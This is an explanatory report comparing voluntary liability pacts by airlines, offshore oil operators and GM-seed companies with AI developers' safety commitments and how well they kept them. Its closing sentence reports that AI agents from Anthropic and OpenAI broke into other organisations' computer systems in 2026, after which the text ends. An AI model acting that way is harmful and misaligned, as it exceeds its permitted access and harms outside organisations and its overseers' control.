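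### From the 1995 agreement to a new treaty

The United States had accepted the $75,000 limit as a temporary measure, but it lasted about 30 years. In the 1970s, governments negotiated changes to the Warsaw Convention that included a much higher limit, but too few ratified them. By 1995, US consumer prices had more than quadrupled since the $75,000 limit was set.

Lawyers for American passengers kept looking for ways around the limit on damages, and the courts were largely willing to help, according to *Carriage by Air in the U.S. Court of Appeals*. The limit was becoming less useful to airlines because they could spend years in court over whether a crash involved wilful misconduct and face unlimited damages if they lost.

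Japanese airlines were the first to give up the Warsaw Convention's limit on compensation for death and injury, in 1992. In October 1995, IATA's members adopted the Intercarrier Agreement on Passenger Liability in Kuala Lumpur. Airlines that signed it promised to remove the limit. A second agreement, in 1996, filled in the details. The airline would pay proven losses of up to SDR 100,000 (about $145,000 at the time) whether or not it was at fault. Above that amount, it could still use the defence in Article 20(1) of the convention.

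Like the 1966 agreement, the Intercarrier Agreement relied on the special contract clause. It was only a promise among airlines to change their conditions of carriage, so each airline still had to make the change itself. In 1997, the European Union passed a regulation that made similar terms mandatory for all its own carriers.

In May 1999, governments adopted the Montreal Convention, which replaces the Warsaw Convention between the states that join it. It uses the same two levels of liability as the airlines' agreements. The convention needed 30 ratifications to take effect and had 22 when *The Time Has Come* appeared. It took effect in November 2003, with the United States among its members.

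| | Year agreed | Limit per passenger | Could the airline avoid paying by proving it was not at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Convention | 1929 | About $8,300 | Yes |
| Montreal Agreement | 1966 | $75,000 | No |
| IATA agreements | 1995 and 1996 | None | Only for losses above SDR 100,000 |
| Montreal Convention | 1999 | None | Only for losses above SDR 100,000 |

If a passenger died on a flight from New York to Paris and the family proved losses of $400,000, the family would have received at most $8,300 in 1965 and $75,000 in 1966, unless it could prove wilful misconduct. Under the IATA agreements, it would have received the full $400,000, or about $145,000 if the airline proved that it had taken all necessary measures.

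Unlike the contracts, the Montreal Convention binds every airline flying between member states, including those that never signed an agreement with IATA. It also provides for regular reviews of the SDR 100,000 figure to reflect inflation. The figure has been SDR 151,880 since December 2024.

### What offshore operators promised

Oil can also escape from wells, platforms and pipelines, which the tanker treaties and TOVALOP did not cover. Thirteen companies signed the Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement (OPOL) on 4 September 1974. The title of the text published in *International Legal Materials*, *Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement* (1974), lists them all, including Exxon, Gulf, Mobil and Texaco, which had also helped to found TOVALOP.

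OPOL took effect on 1 May 1975. It applies to offshore facilities in the waters of "designated states", which include the United Kingdom, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands. With limited exceptions, each facility's operator accepts strict liability for pollution damage and for the cost of remedial measures such as clean-up.

The original limit appears to have been about $16 million per incident. Members raised it several times, and it stood at $120 million when BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. They have since raised it to $250 million, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The United Kingdom National Contingency Plan for Responding to Marine Pollution Incidents* (2024). Half is for pollution damage and half for remedial measures.

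This is still small compared with a worst case like the Gulf of Mexico spill, which cost BP more than $60 billion. In January 2011, a committee of British MPs said that OPOL's limit, then worth £158 million, was insufficient, according to a press notice on Wired-Gov. The committee also wanted more clarity about which companies would be liable, so that taxpayers would not have to pay for a spill. The limit has not changed since, but it applies only to claims under OPOL, and victims can still go to court for more.

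### What happens if a member cannot pay

OPOL has two safeguards against an operator that runs out of money.

First, each operator must show in advance that it can pay. The Offshore Pollution Liability Association (2017), which administers the agreement, accepts insurance, a guarantee from another company or proof that the operator can cover the cost itself. An operator that relies on insurance needs at least $250 million of cover per incident and $500 million per year, with a deductible of no more than $10 million. OPOL does not apply to a facility if the operator provides no evidence for it.

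Second, the other members guarantee the payment. Suppose an operator becomes insolvent after a spill, its insurer refuses to pay, and valid claims come to $90 million for clean-up and $60 million for lost fishing and tourism. The other members would have to pay the full $150 million. TOVALOP had no such guarantee, since each tanker owner relied on its own insurer.

The guarantee gives members a reason to check one another's finances, because a large company that has carefully insured its own platforms could otherwise have to pay for a small competitor that has not.

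Claimants have less control over the process. They must first claim from the operator. If the operator fails to pay, the association investigates and its directors make the final decision on what the other members owe. Disputes about the association's rules go to arbitration in London. Outsiders have no right to enforce those rules under the English statute on third-party beneficiaries, though any rights they have apart from that statute are unaffected.

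An operator cannot easily leave OPOL. Clause XI, as printed in *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, a legal reference work, normally allows a member to withdraw only if it has no facilities covered by the agreement. A member that votes against a change to the agreement may also leave within 60 days. Ending the agreement takes 75% of the votes cast and at least three years' notice. CRISTAL's members could leave on six months' notice, so victims of an offshore spill can be more confident that the operator will still be bound by its commitment.

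### The 1977 convention that no state ratified

While OPOL was starting up, governments were negotiating a treaty on the same subject. Nine north-west European states met in London in 1975 and 1976, with an oil industry body among the observers, according to the *Final Act of the Intergovernmental Conference on the Convention on Civil Liability* (1976). The treaty opened for signature on 1 May 1977.

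The *Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* would have made operators strictly liable, up to SDR 30 million (about $35 million) for the first five years and SDR 40 million after that. It would also have given victims several rights that OPOL does not:

- They could have claimed directly from the operator's insurer.
- They could have sued either where the damage happened or in the state that controlled the installation.
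- Courts in other member states would have had to enforce the judgment without reopening the case.

The convention needed only four ratifications. Six states signed it: West Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. None has ratified it, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *UK Depositary Status List*.

It is not clear how much OPOL contributed to this. One possible reason is that governments had less need for a treaty once operators had promised to pay. Another is that they disagreed about liability limits. Article 15 allowed a state to set a higher limit for its own installations, or no limit at all, which suggests that the negotiators could not agree on a single figure. A state that wanted unlimited liability could also pass its own law without joining the convention, as Norway did.

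OPOL now offers more than four times the convention's basic limit. But the convention had a procedure for raising its limits, so victims would not necessarily have been worse off under it.

People in Indonesia had no agreement like OPOL to protect them when oil escaped from the Montara well in Australian waters in 2009. Indonesian seaweed farmers sued in an Australian court and had to prove that the operator was negligent. They won in 2021, almost 12 years after the spill, and the operator agreed to settle for A$192.5 million the following year.

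There is no worldwide treaty on offshore spills. In 2023, a working group of the Comité Maritime International (CMI), an association of maritime lawyers, was still editing a draft. A minority of the group would not agree to compensation for environmental damage, according to CMI's *Half Yearly Report of the Offshore Activities IWG 2023* (2023).

### How licensing supports OPOL

The British government calls OPOL voluntary, but its energy department requires every licensed operator either to join or to have liability cover of the same value. In *Offshore Industry Compensation Regime*, a presentation on behalf of OPOL, Scott describes membership itself as a condition of the operating licence. The difference is small in practice because, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, all active licensed operators in UK waters are members.

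The licence also closes the gap left by OPOL's exit clause. If members voted to raise the limit to $500 million, an operator that voted against could leave within the 60 days allowed, but it would still have to show the energy department that it had equivalent cover. It would save little by leaving and would lose the other members' guarantee.

The government also benefits, because it can ask the association which members operate in its waters and whether they have provided evidence of their finances. The industry does much of the checking that officials would have to do under a public insurance scheme.

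### Would the contracts have held without the state?

The 1966 airline agreement would probably not have existed without the American threat to leave the convention. Airlines could have used the special contract clause at any time since the convention took effect, but they did not jointly agree to a higher limit until the United States was about to leave. An airline that stayed out of the agreement would still have had lower costs than its competitors if US permits had not required it to accept the same terms.

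The 1995 agreement is better evidence that airlines could act by themselves. No government had given formal notice to leave the convention this time, and the airlines gave up a liability limit that the treaty still allowed them. But they were responding to expensive lawsuits and to governments that had made clear they wanted change. Whatever an airline's reasons for making the promise, once it was in the ticket, passengers could enforce it in court even if the airline regretted it.

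OPOL is harder to judge. Its founders signed while governments were considering a treaty, which gave the companies a reason to act first. That pressure faded as years passed without ratification, but the agreement survived and its liability limit rose. Its strict exit terms would have kept existing operators in for some time. But those terms could not have made new operators join, and without the licence requirement, a small company with one ageing platform might well have stayed out to save the cost of insurance.

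Neither state needed a treaty to apply this pressure. The United States was close to leaving the Warsaw Convention when it used its power over air routes to support a contract, and the United Kingdom supports OPOL through its licences without having ratified the 1977 convention. A government that rejects an AI liability treaty could likewise require frontier developers to sign a private agreement, if it controls something they need as much as an airline needs its routes.

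## What did six seed companies promise when the biosafety treaty lacked liability rules?

In 2010, while governments were negotiating liability rules for damage to biodiversity from genetically modified organisms, six leading producers of genetically modified crops brought a contract called the Compact into force. Each company promised to repair or pay for such damage if its own organisms caused it. A government can take a company to arbitration under the Compact, whereas CRISTAL's managers made the final decision on every oil spill claim.

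### A treaty that left liability for later

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty about moving "living modified organisms" between countries. These are living things, such as seeds, with new combinations of genes produced by modern biotechnology. The protocol includes a procedure for getting an importing country's agreement before they enter its environment. Governments adopted it in January 2000, and it took effect in September 2003. It had 157 members by around 2010, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

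The protocol did not settle who would pay if a modified organism harmed the environment. Many developing-country delegates and campaigners had wanted it to include liability rules, and used the slogan "No liability, no Protocol", as Lorch recalls in *Biotech Companies COMPACTing their responsibilties* (2012). Instead, Article 27 required members to start a process for agreeing on such rules and to try to finish it within four years. Members set up a working group in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004.

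The United States could not join the protocol because only members of its parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, may do so. The country is still not a member, as Dunne notes in *Half of nations meet UN deadline for nature-loss reporting* (2026). Argentina and Canada, which also export large amounts of modified crops, had signed the protocol but not ratified it when the Compact took effect.

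Three of the six companies, Dow AgroSciences, DuPont and Monsanto, were American. BASF and Bayer CropScience were German, and Syngenta was Swiss. The United States would have had no duty to apply whatever liability rules governments agreed on.

### Why the companies made an offer

The companies began work on the Compact around late 2006 through their trade association, CropLife International. According to the association's *A Compact (Contractual Compensation Mechanism)* (2008), they did so largely because people kept asking, "If your products are so safe, why don't you stand behind them?"

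Their representative, Tom Carrato, described the idea to negotiators in Colombia in March 2008 and told them that company directors would need to understand its value to the negotiations before they could justify the cost. A month later, CropLife International's *A Compact (Contractual Compensation Agreement)* (2008) called the Compact an alternative to compulsory compensation funds and "onerous financial security requirements". If the Compact had no effect on the talks, each company would weigh that in deciding whether to go ahead.

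The companies offered more in a contract, the Compact, than they wanted governments to put in a treaty. In the treaty talks, they argued that liability should depend on fault, but under the Compact they accepted strict liability, with some defences. One possible reason is that in their own contract they could decide who could claim, what counted as damage and how much they would pay.

CropLife International presented the Compact at the protocol members' meeting in Bonn in May 2008. On 15 September 2010, it announced in a press release carried by Technology Networks that the contract was in force. The next members' meeting, in Nagoya, Japan, was due to begin less than four weeks later.

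### How a government makes a claim

Only a state can claim, and only for damage within its own borders. The 2008 draft also required the state to be a member of the Cartagena Protocol. The companies dropped this condition in the amended text of November 2010, *The Compact* (2010), which allows claims from any member of the United Nations or the World Trade Organization. A state outside the protocol, such as Argentina, can therefore claim.

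A claim goes through these steps:

1. The government signs an arbitration agreement and sends it to the Compact's executive director with a claim form and plausible evidence for each part of its case.
2. The company has ten days to sign the same agreement. If it does not, the executive director signs for it, so the company cannot block the claim by refusing.
3. The executive director passes the claim to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, within 20 days of receiving it. If this does not happen, the government can send the claim itself.
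4. A commissioner appointed by that organisation checks the claim, normally within 120 days. The company then has 60 days to answer.
5. The two sides have 90 days to reach a settlement with a conciliator's help.
6. If they fail, a tribunal decides the case under the organisation's environmental arbitration rules, as modified by the Compact's bylaws. Neither side can appeal.

If both sides used all the time allowed, without extensions, arbitration would begin after about 290 days. The hearings are confidential, but the final award is normally public, with confidential information removed.

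Each side pays for its own lawyers and half the cost of the tribunal. But the company repays a winning country's costs, in proportion to the company's share of responsibility, if that country is one of the least developed countries, a small island developing state or a member of a group of 17 countries with unusually rich biodiversity, including Brazil, India and Indonesia.

A farmer or conservation group cannot file a claim but can report the damage to the authorities. Where national law allows, they can also sue their government to make it file a claim.

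### What the government has to prove

The government must prove each part of its claim with clear and convincing evidence. This standard is higher than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases, but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The evidence must come from peer-reviewed, generally accepted scientific methods, and the results must be repeatable.

Suppose one of the companies sells maize that makes its own insecticide, and a butterfly starts to disappear from the countryside around the fields. The government would have to show:

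- what state the butterfly population was in before the change, using data from the previous 25 years (the baseline)
- that there has been a measurable change from the baseline
- that the change is significant and adverse, for example because the butterfly can no longer survive in its habitat in the long term
- that this type of maize can cause such a change, that it did so here, and that the harm came directly from the genetic modification.

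A fall in the butterfly's numbers would not count as damage if the butterfly could recover naturally. The mere presence of modified genes in a wild plant would not count either. If the butterfly was the pest the maize was designed to kill, its disappearance would not in itself be damage.

The company can then raise any of six defences:

- an exceptional natural event
- war or civil unrest
- misuse of the organism by someone else
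- compliance with compulsory measures imposed by the state
- a risk that the company had assessed and the state had accepted when it authorised the organism
- a risk from an activity that the state had specifically authorised.

The company must prove its defence to the same high standard. The tribunal then decides what percentage of the damage the defence accounts for and reduces the company's share.

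### What the company has to pay

The Compact favours remediation, which means restoring the species or ecosystem until it can sustain itself. A tribunal can award compensation instead only in limited circumstances, such as when restoration is impossible or would cost more than the damage is worth. The tribunal must also consider any benefits of the modified organism. If no remedy can preserve those benefits, the tribunal decides what is fair and may order no remedy.

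For one incident, the liability limit is SDR 30 million (more than $45 million in 2010) for remediation or SDR 15 million for compensation. For all incidents caused by the same organism, the limits are SDR 150 million and SDR 75 million. Once claims reach a limit, a government can bring no more claims for that incident or organism.

The calculation is more complicated when a government needs both remedies. The companies give an example in which remediation costs SDR 30 million and the government's other losses come to SDR 10 million. Remediation alone would use up the whole limit. If the government shows good cause, the tribunal can still award some compensation, up to the lower of two figures. One is SDR 15 million. The other is compensation's share of the total cost, multiplied by SDR 15 million:

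10 ÷ (30 + 10) × 15 million = 3.75 million

The government can therefore receive SDR 3.75 million in compensation, but the amount for remediation falls to SDR 26.25 million. It still gets SDR 30 million in total, against losses of SDR 40 million. Compensation is always less than 100% of the total cost, so the second figure is always the lower one in cases like this.

The table compares this example with two others, assuming that the company is responsible for all the damage and the government shows good cause where it needs to. Amounts are in millions of SDR.

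| Cost of remediation | Other losses | Awarded for remediation | Awarded as compensation | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 26.25 | 3.75 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30 |

Neighbouring countries may have to share one limit, because damage that crosses a border counts as a single incident. If an organism caused equal damage in three adjoining countries, and restoration cost SDR 20 million in each, they would get SDR 10 million each. If one of them did not claim, the other two would still get SDR 10 million each, because the company could ask the tribunal to reduce the limit by a third.

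A government must also claim before the earliest of three deadlines: three years after it knew or should have known about the damage, three years after a citizen's effective notice of it, and 20 years after the organism's first authorisation or release in the country. A government that first authorised a modified crop in 1996 could not claim after 2016, even for damage that nobody had noticed by then.

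### No common fund and no shared liability

CropLife International cited international oil spill compensation as a model, but the Compact has no equivalent of CRISTAL's common fund. Each company pays only for its own share of the damage. CropLife compared the arrangement to self-insurance in *Liability & Redress*, a fact sheet for the Bonn meeting.

Suppose restoring a wetland would cost SDR 20 million. The tribunal attributes 50% of the damage to a member company, 20% to an exceptional flood and 30% to a seed importer outside the Compact that ignored the planting rules. The member pays SDR 10 million. The government can try to recover the importer's SDR 6 million under national law, but nobody owes it the SDR 4 million attributed to the flood.

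If a member refuses to obey an award, the other members must take it to court. If they do not act within 90 days, the government can bring the same case as a third-party beneficiary. It can also ask a national court to enforce the award. CRISTAL gave victims none of these rights. But unlike OPOL's members, who must pay when an operator fails, the other members do not have to pay the award themselves, so these rights may be of little use against a bankrupt company.

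Members must show that they could pay, and may use their own assets as proof. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Study on Financial Security Mechanisms* (2021), by the legal scholar Michael Faure, explains that a company's reserves may be gone by the time damage occurs, and that tax authorities or other creditors may have a stronger claim to what is left. OPOL lets an operator rely on its own assets only if it has a high credit rating. Under the Compact, a committee of member companies sets the financial criteria, with advice from an outside consultant.

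The companies hoped that insurers would eventually cover these obligations, which would also help smaller firms join. Insurers have been reluctant because they cannot estimate how likely damage is or how much it would cost. Faure notes that the literature gives this reluctance as one reason the companies created the Compact.

### Duties to prevent damage

The Compact commits its members to work to prevent damage as well as to compensate for it. Members must follow an industry code for managing modified organisms, and an independent audit or another neutral process must confirm that they do. Those that obtain authorisation for an organism must assess its risks and publish a summary. If someone alleges damage, the company responsible must investigate, reassess the risks and consult the country's authorities. It must also take any necessary and practicable measures to limit the harm, which may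 include withdrawing the organism.

These duties are much harder for a government to use than the promise to pay. If a company breaks them, the only consequence under the Compact is to that company's membership. Expelling a careless company would be a poor way to protect the public, because later victims could lose their route to arbitration.

### Critics and the companies' replies

The critic Lorch objects that the Compact ignores the losses people are most likely to suffer. It offers no compensation to a farmer whose organic crop is contaminated with modified genes, or to someone whose health is harmed. The companies replied in 2008 that national law already covered such losses and that people could generally insure against them. The Compact does leave people free to sue under national law. But Faure found that insurance policies usually exclude all damage related to modified organisms,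 including damage to property, so insurance is less available than the companies suggested.

Lorch also quotes Currie, who wrote in 2010 that the Compact "would exclude virtually all eventual claims". The high standard of proof and the need for a baseline make claims difficult, especially for countries that have never surveyed their wildlife. The companies defend the standard of proof by citing the Trail Smelter case, in which a tribunal applied the same standard to damage in the United States from a Canadian smelter's fumes. But that pollution came from a known site, and the effects of a modified crop on a wild species may be much harder to separate from those of farming and the weather.

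The tribunal can divide responsibility by percentage, as in the wetland example, so Lorch goes too far in claiming that the Compact excludes any damage with more than one cause.

Her objection about risk assessments is stronger. The Cartagena Protocol requires governments to base import decisions on risk assessments, but under the Compact a company can use an accepted assessment as a defence. The defence applies only if the damage matches the type, size and likelihood of harm that the company predicted. Even so, a government that approves a crop after the company has warned of a harm may have to bear the loss if that harm occurs as predicted.

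Lorch also argues that a government gives up its right to go to court and submits to a system in which the industry is both defendant and judge. The first claim is overstated, because a government can go to court instead of using the Compact. It just can't pursue a Compact claim while suing the same company over the same incident in its own courts. The companies also provided for a government that loses its claim and then sues elsewhere. If a government later wins in court, it must return anything it received under the Compact for the same damage.

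The second part of the criticism was more justified in 2008, when the plan was for a committee of the companies' own experts to review each claim before arbitration. Under the 2010 text, an independent commissioner reviews claims instead. The companies still approve the lists from which the Permanent Court of Arbitration normally chooses commissioners and arbitrators, although any state can nominate candidates.

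### Did the Compact hold up the treaty talks?

In an undated web page, *Compact*, ifrik accuses the companies of derailing the 2008 Bonn meeting, after which governments postponed a decision on liability until 2010. Lorch agrees that the companies wanted to undermine the talks, but says governments rejected their proposal and kept negotiating. She also reports that the companies later denied ever wanting to obstruct a treaty. In the 2010 text, they wrote that the Compact's arbitration system "is complementary to and cannot replace" international rules.

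The companies' documents from 2008 show that they wanted to influence the treaty. They offered the Compact as an alternative to a compulsory fund and made clear that their decision to sign might depend on how governments responded. But the documents do not show that the companies caused the delay. Governments had been negotiating for about four years and still disagreed when Carrato described the Compact to the working group. The companies also did not withdraw their offer when governments continued with the treaty.

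The companies got much of what they had asked for. The Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which governments adopted in October 2010, creates no compensation fund and lets each member decide whether to require insurance or other financial security. It also relies mainly on national authorities instead of courts, as the industry had proposed. According to the American Society of International Law, 116 states approved the text after almost ten years of negotiation, though not everyone was satisfied. The negotiations began as an attempt to write new international liability rules, but the final text largely permits governments to use national ones.

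Governments may have had their own reasons for avoiding a fund, so the similarity does not prove that the Compact persuaded them. The companies continued their efforts after 2010, and in 2012 Lorch criticised them for drafting model laws to help countries put the new treaty into effect.

### What the Supplementary Protocol added

Members of the Supplementary Protocol must require an "operator" to deal with damage from modified organisms that have crossed a border. The definition reproduced by EU Monitor covers anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism, which could include the company that holds the permit. National law determines who counts as the operator.

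| | The Compact | The Supplementary Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes on duties | Companies that sign | States that ratify, which must then impose duties on operators |
| Who decides what a company must do | An arbitration tribunal, if there is no settlement | National authorities |
| When a company must act | When the government has proved damage or the company has settled | When damage has occurred or is sufficiently likely |
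| Is a baseline necessary? | Yes | Only where one is available |
| Liability limit | SDR 30 million per incident | Up to national law |

The treaty gives governments more power to act early and makes damage easier to establish, but it took effect only in March 2018, more than seven years after its adoption. Only members of the Cartagena Protocol can join, which excludes the United States.

Suppose that in 2015 a modified crop from an American company had damaged a wild species in Argentina. The Supplementary Protocol would not have helped, because it was not in force and Argentina could not have joined it without first ratifying the Cartagena Protocol. Argentina could have claimed under the Compact, but it would have had to meet the high standard of proof.

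### Claims and mergers since 2010

It is not clear whether any government has ever made a claim under the Compact. The companies must publish the number of claims each year and summarize those that have ended, so any claim should have left a public record. The Convention on Biological Diversity's study describes the Compact in some detail but does not mention any claims.

The companies would probably not find the lack of claims surprising. When the Compact came into force, CropLife's Denise Dewar said that genetically modified crops had not harmed biodiversity in more than 15 years of commercial use, according to The Philippine Star's *Biotech firms craft framework for settling claims for biodiversity* (2010). But governments may also have found damage too difficult to prove. Without a decided case, nobody knows how a tribunal would apply the rules.

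Mergers have since reduced the six companies to four. Dow and DuPont merged in 2017 and later moved their seed businesses into a new company, Corteva. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and sold part of its own seed business to BASF. Syngenta remained a separate business after the Chinese state-owned company ChemChina bought it in 2017.

The Compact still existed in 2021, according to Faure, but he does not list its members. Under the 2010 terms, Bayer's membership would also cover Monsanto, because a member's promises bind the companies it controls. Corteva would probably have had to agree in writing to take over the responsibilities of Dow AgroSciences and DuPont. Otherwise, those two companies would count as having withdrawn. The companies amended the text again in September 2012, and it is unclear whether they changed these rules or whether Corteva signed.

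Any member can leave on 12 months' notice, but not to avoid a claim, and it must still answer claims that governments have already made. But damage to a species can take many years to appear, and the 2010 text is unclear about whether a company that had left for other reasons would have to pay for damage discovered later.

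## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept their word?

Since 2023, AI developers have made a series of promises about safety. They have a better record of keeping promises with a visible result, such as publishing a document, than those that outsiders cannot check. All the main promises aim to prevent harm, and none commits a developer to pay people harmed by an AI system.

| Promise | Companies | Main duty | How it can end |
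|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models, protect them from theft and report on them | Lapses when regulations cover the same issues |
| Safety policies, from September 2023 | 12 by late 2025 | Varies by company | The company can rewrite its policy |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety policy and stay within its risk limits | No end date, but companies can change their approach |
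| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | The company can withdraw its pledge |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Set up four layers of controls and audits | A company can stop without a legal penalty |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

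- test their models, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from theft
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help people recognise audio and images made with AI
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are
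- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- use AI to work on major problems, such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments did not cover every model. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company slightly behind its competitors could launch a new model that the text did not cover. The September text compared each new model with the company's own best one, which would still exclude a smaller, cheaper version of that model.

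The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

### How the sixteen companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point on a question if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

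The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The results varied greatly between commitments:

- Companies averaged 92% for helping people recognise AI-made content. This flatters them, because half of the 16 did not make audio or image models and many got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.
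- They averaged 34% for rewarding people who report weaknesses. Eight companies scored zero, which is surprising because a reward scheme only works if people know about it.
- They averaged 17% for protecting model weights, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the lower figure is the one that fits its scores for individual companies.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let a US government institute test their models.

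A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the companies had not agreed to publish evidence of what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting. A developer might protect its model weights very well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. The 17% figure is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of how easy the weights would be to steal.

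Wang and colleagues also scored generously by giving a company credit for constructive steps even if its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

The commitments were vaguely worded, which made them harder to score. The companies promised, for example, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", without saying what that would take. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, nearly a quarter, and settled these with their co-authors. When people who have read the same documents can disagree on whether a company kept its promise, the company can easily claim that it did.

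The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the association has published technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments. But its members are also among the largest developers and may just have had more staff to do the work and write about it.

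### What the companies promised in Seoul

Governments also sought promises at a series of international summits. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

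The next summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Unlike the White House commitments, these drew signatories from well beyond North America. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China among the original signatories.

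Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models throughout their development and use. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

As written, this is the strongest promise that a large group of AI developers has made. But each company sets its own thresholds. One company might decide that a model is too dangerous if it gives a chemistry student significant help with making a nerve agent, while another might draw the line at a model that could design a new weapon by itself. The second company could then sell a model that the first had ruled out, without either breaking its promise.

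*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced in AGORA, 2024) also lets companies change how they meet the commitments as the science develops. They are supposed to explain such changes publicly.

### Who published a safety policy

The companies also promised to publish their safety policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This is much easier to check than whether a company protects its model weights.

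Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. Its press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), names Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them. Meta and xAI were both on METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, but xAI had published only a draft. The Midas Project was therefore judging more than whether a company had published a document.

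By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had still published nothing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. The Seoul commitments had brought in companies from a country outside the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but those companies had not done what they promised. The other five were not Chinese, so nationality alone does not explain the failure to publish.

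The deadline probably had some effect. More than half of the policies that companies had published or announced by late 2025 dated from that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Some companies would no doubt have written one anyway. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit.

### What the policies commit companies to

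A company can publish a policy on time and still promise very little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of 12 developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria, covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it decides who is responsible.

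Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the scores are also low because companies have not adopted practices their competitors already use.

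Much of the weakness is in the wording. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. If tests showed that a model could help someone attack a power grid, a company that had promised to "consider" a pause could discuss one, decide to carry on, and still comply with its policy.

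Few companies had anyone independent who could object. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose main job is to oversee risk.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their promises when they revised their policies, without clearly saying why. A company may have good reason to change a rule that did not work, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is fixing a rule or backing away from a promise unless it lists and explains its changes.

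The study measured what companies had written, not what they did, so a careless company with a good policy would outscore a careful one with a badly written policy.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the highest-scoring of the 12, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a dangerous model. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

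If Anthropic trained a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks and its safeguards were not ready, the earlier policy would have required it to stop until they were. Version 3.0 would let it continue if a competitor was only a few weeks behind.

Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful developers stop and others do not, the least careful companies set the pace, and those that stopped lose their influence over how the technology develops.

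The newsletter Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". The case against it is that the new policy no longer requires a pause when a competitor is close behind, which is when a company is most likely to cut corners. If several companies have similar models, none has a significant lead, and each can cite the others as a reason to continue. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies that judge their risks against competitors' could all lower their standards together.

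Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company acting alone, but it weakens the idea that unilateral policies can replace a treaty. If a company will keep a costly promise only while its competitors do the same, the companies need to make that promise together. Tanker owners had less of this problem, because joining TOVALOP did not require an owner to stop carrying oil while its competitors continued.

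### Pauses that companies carried out

Both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work later in 2026, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

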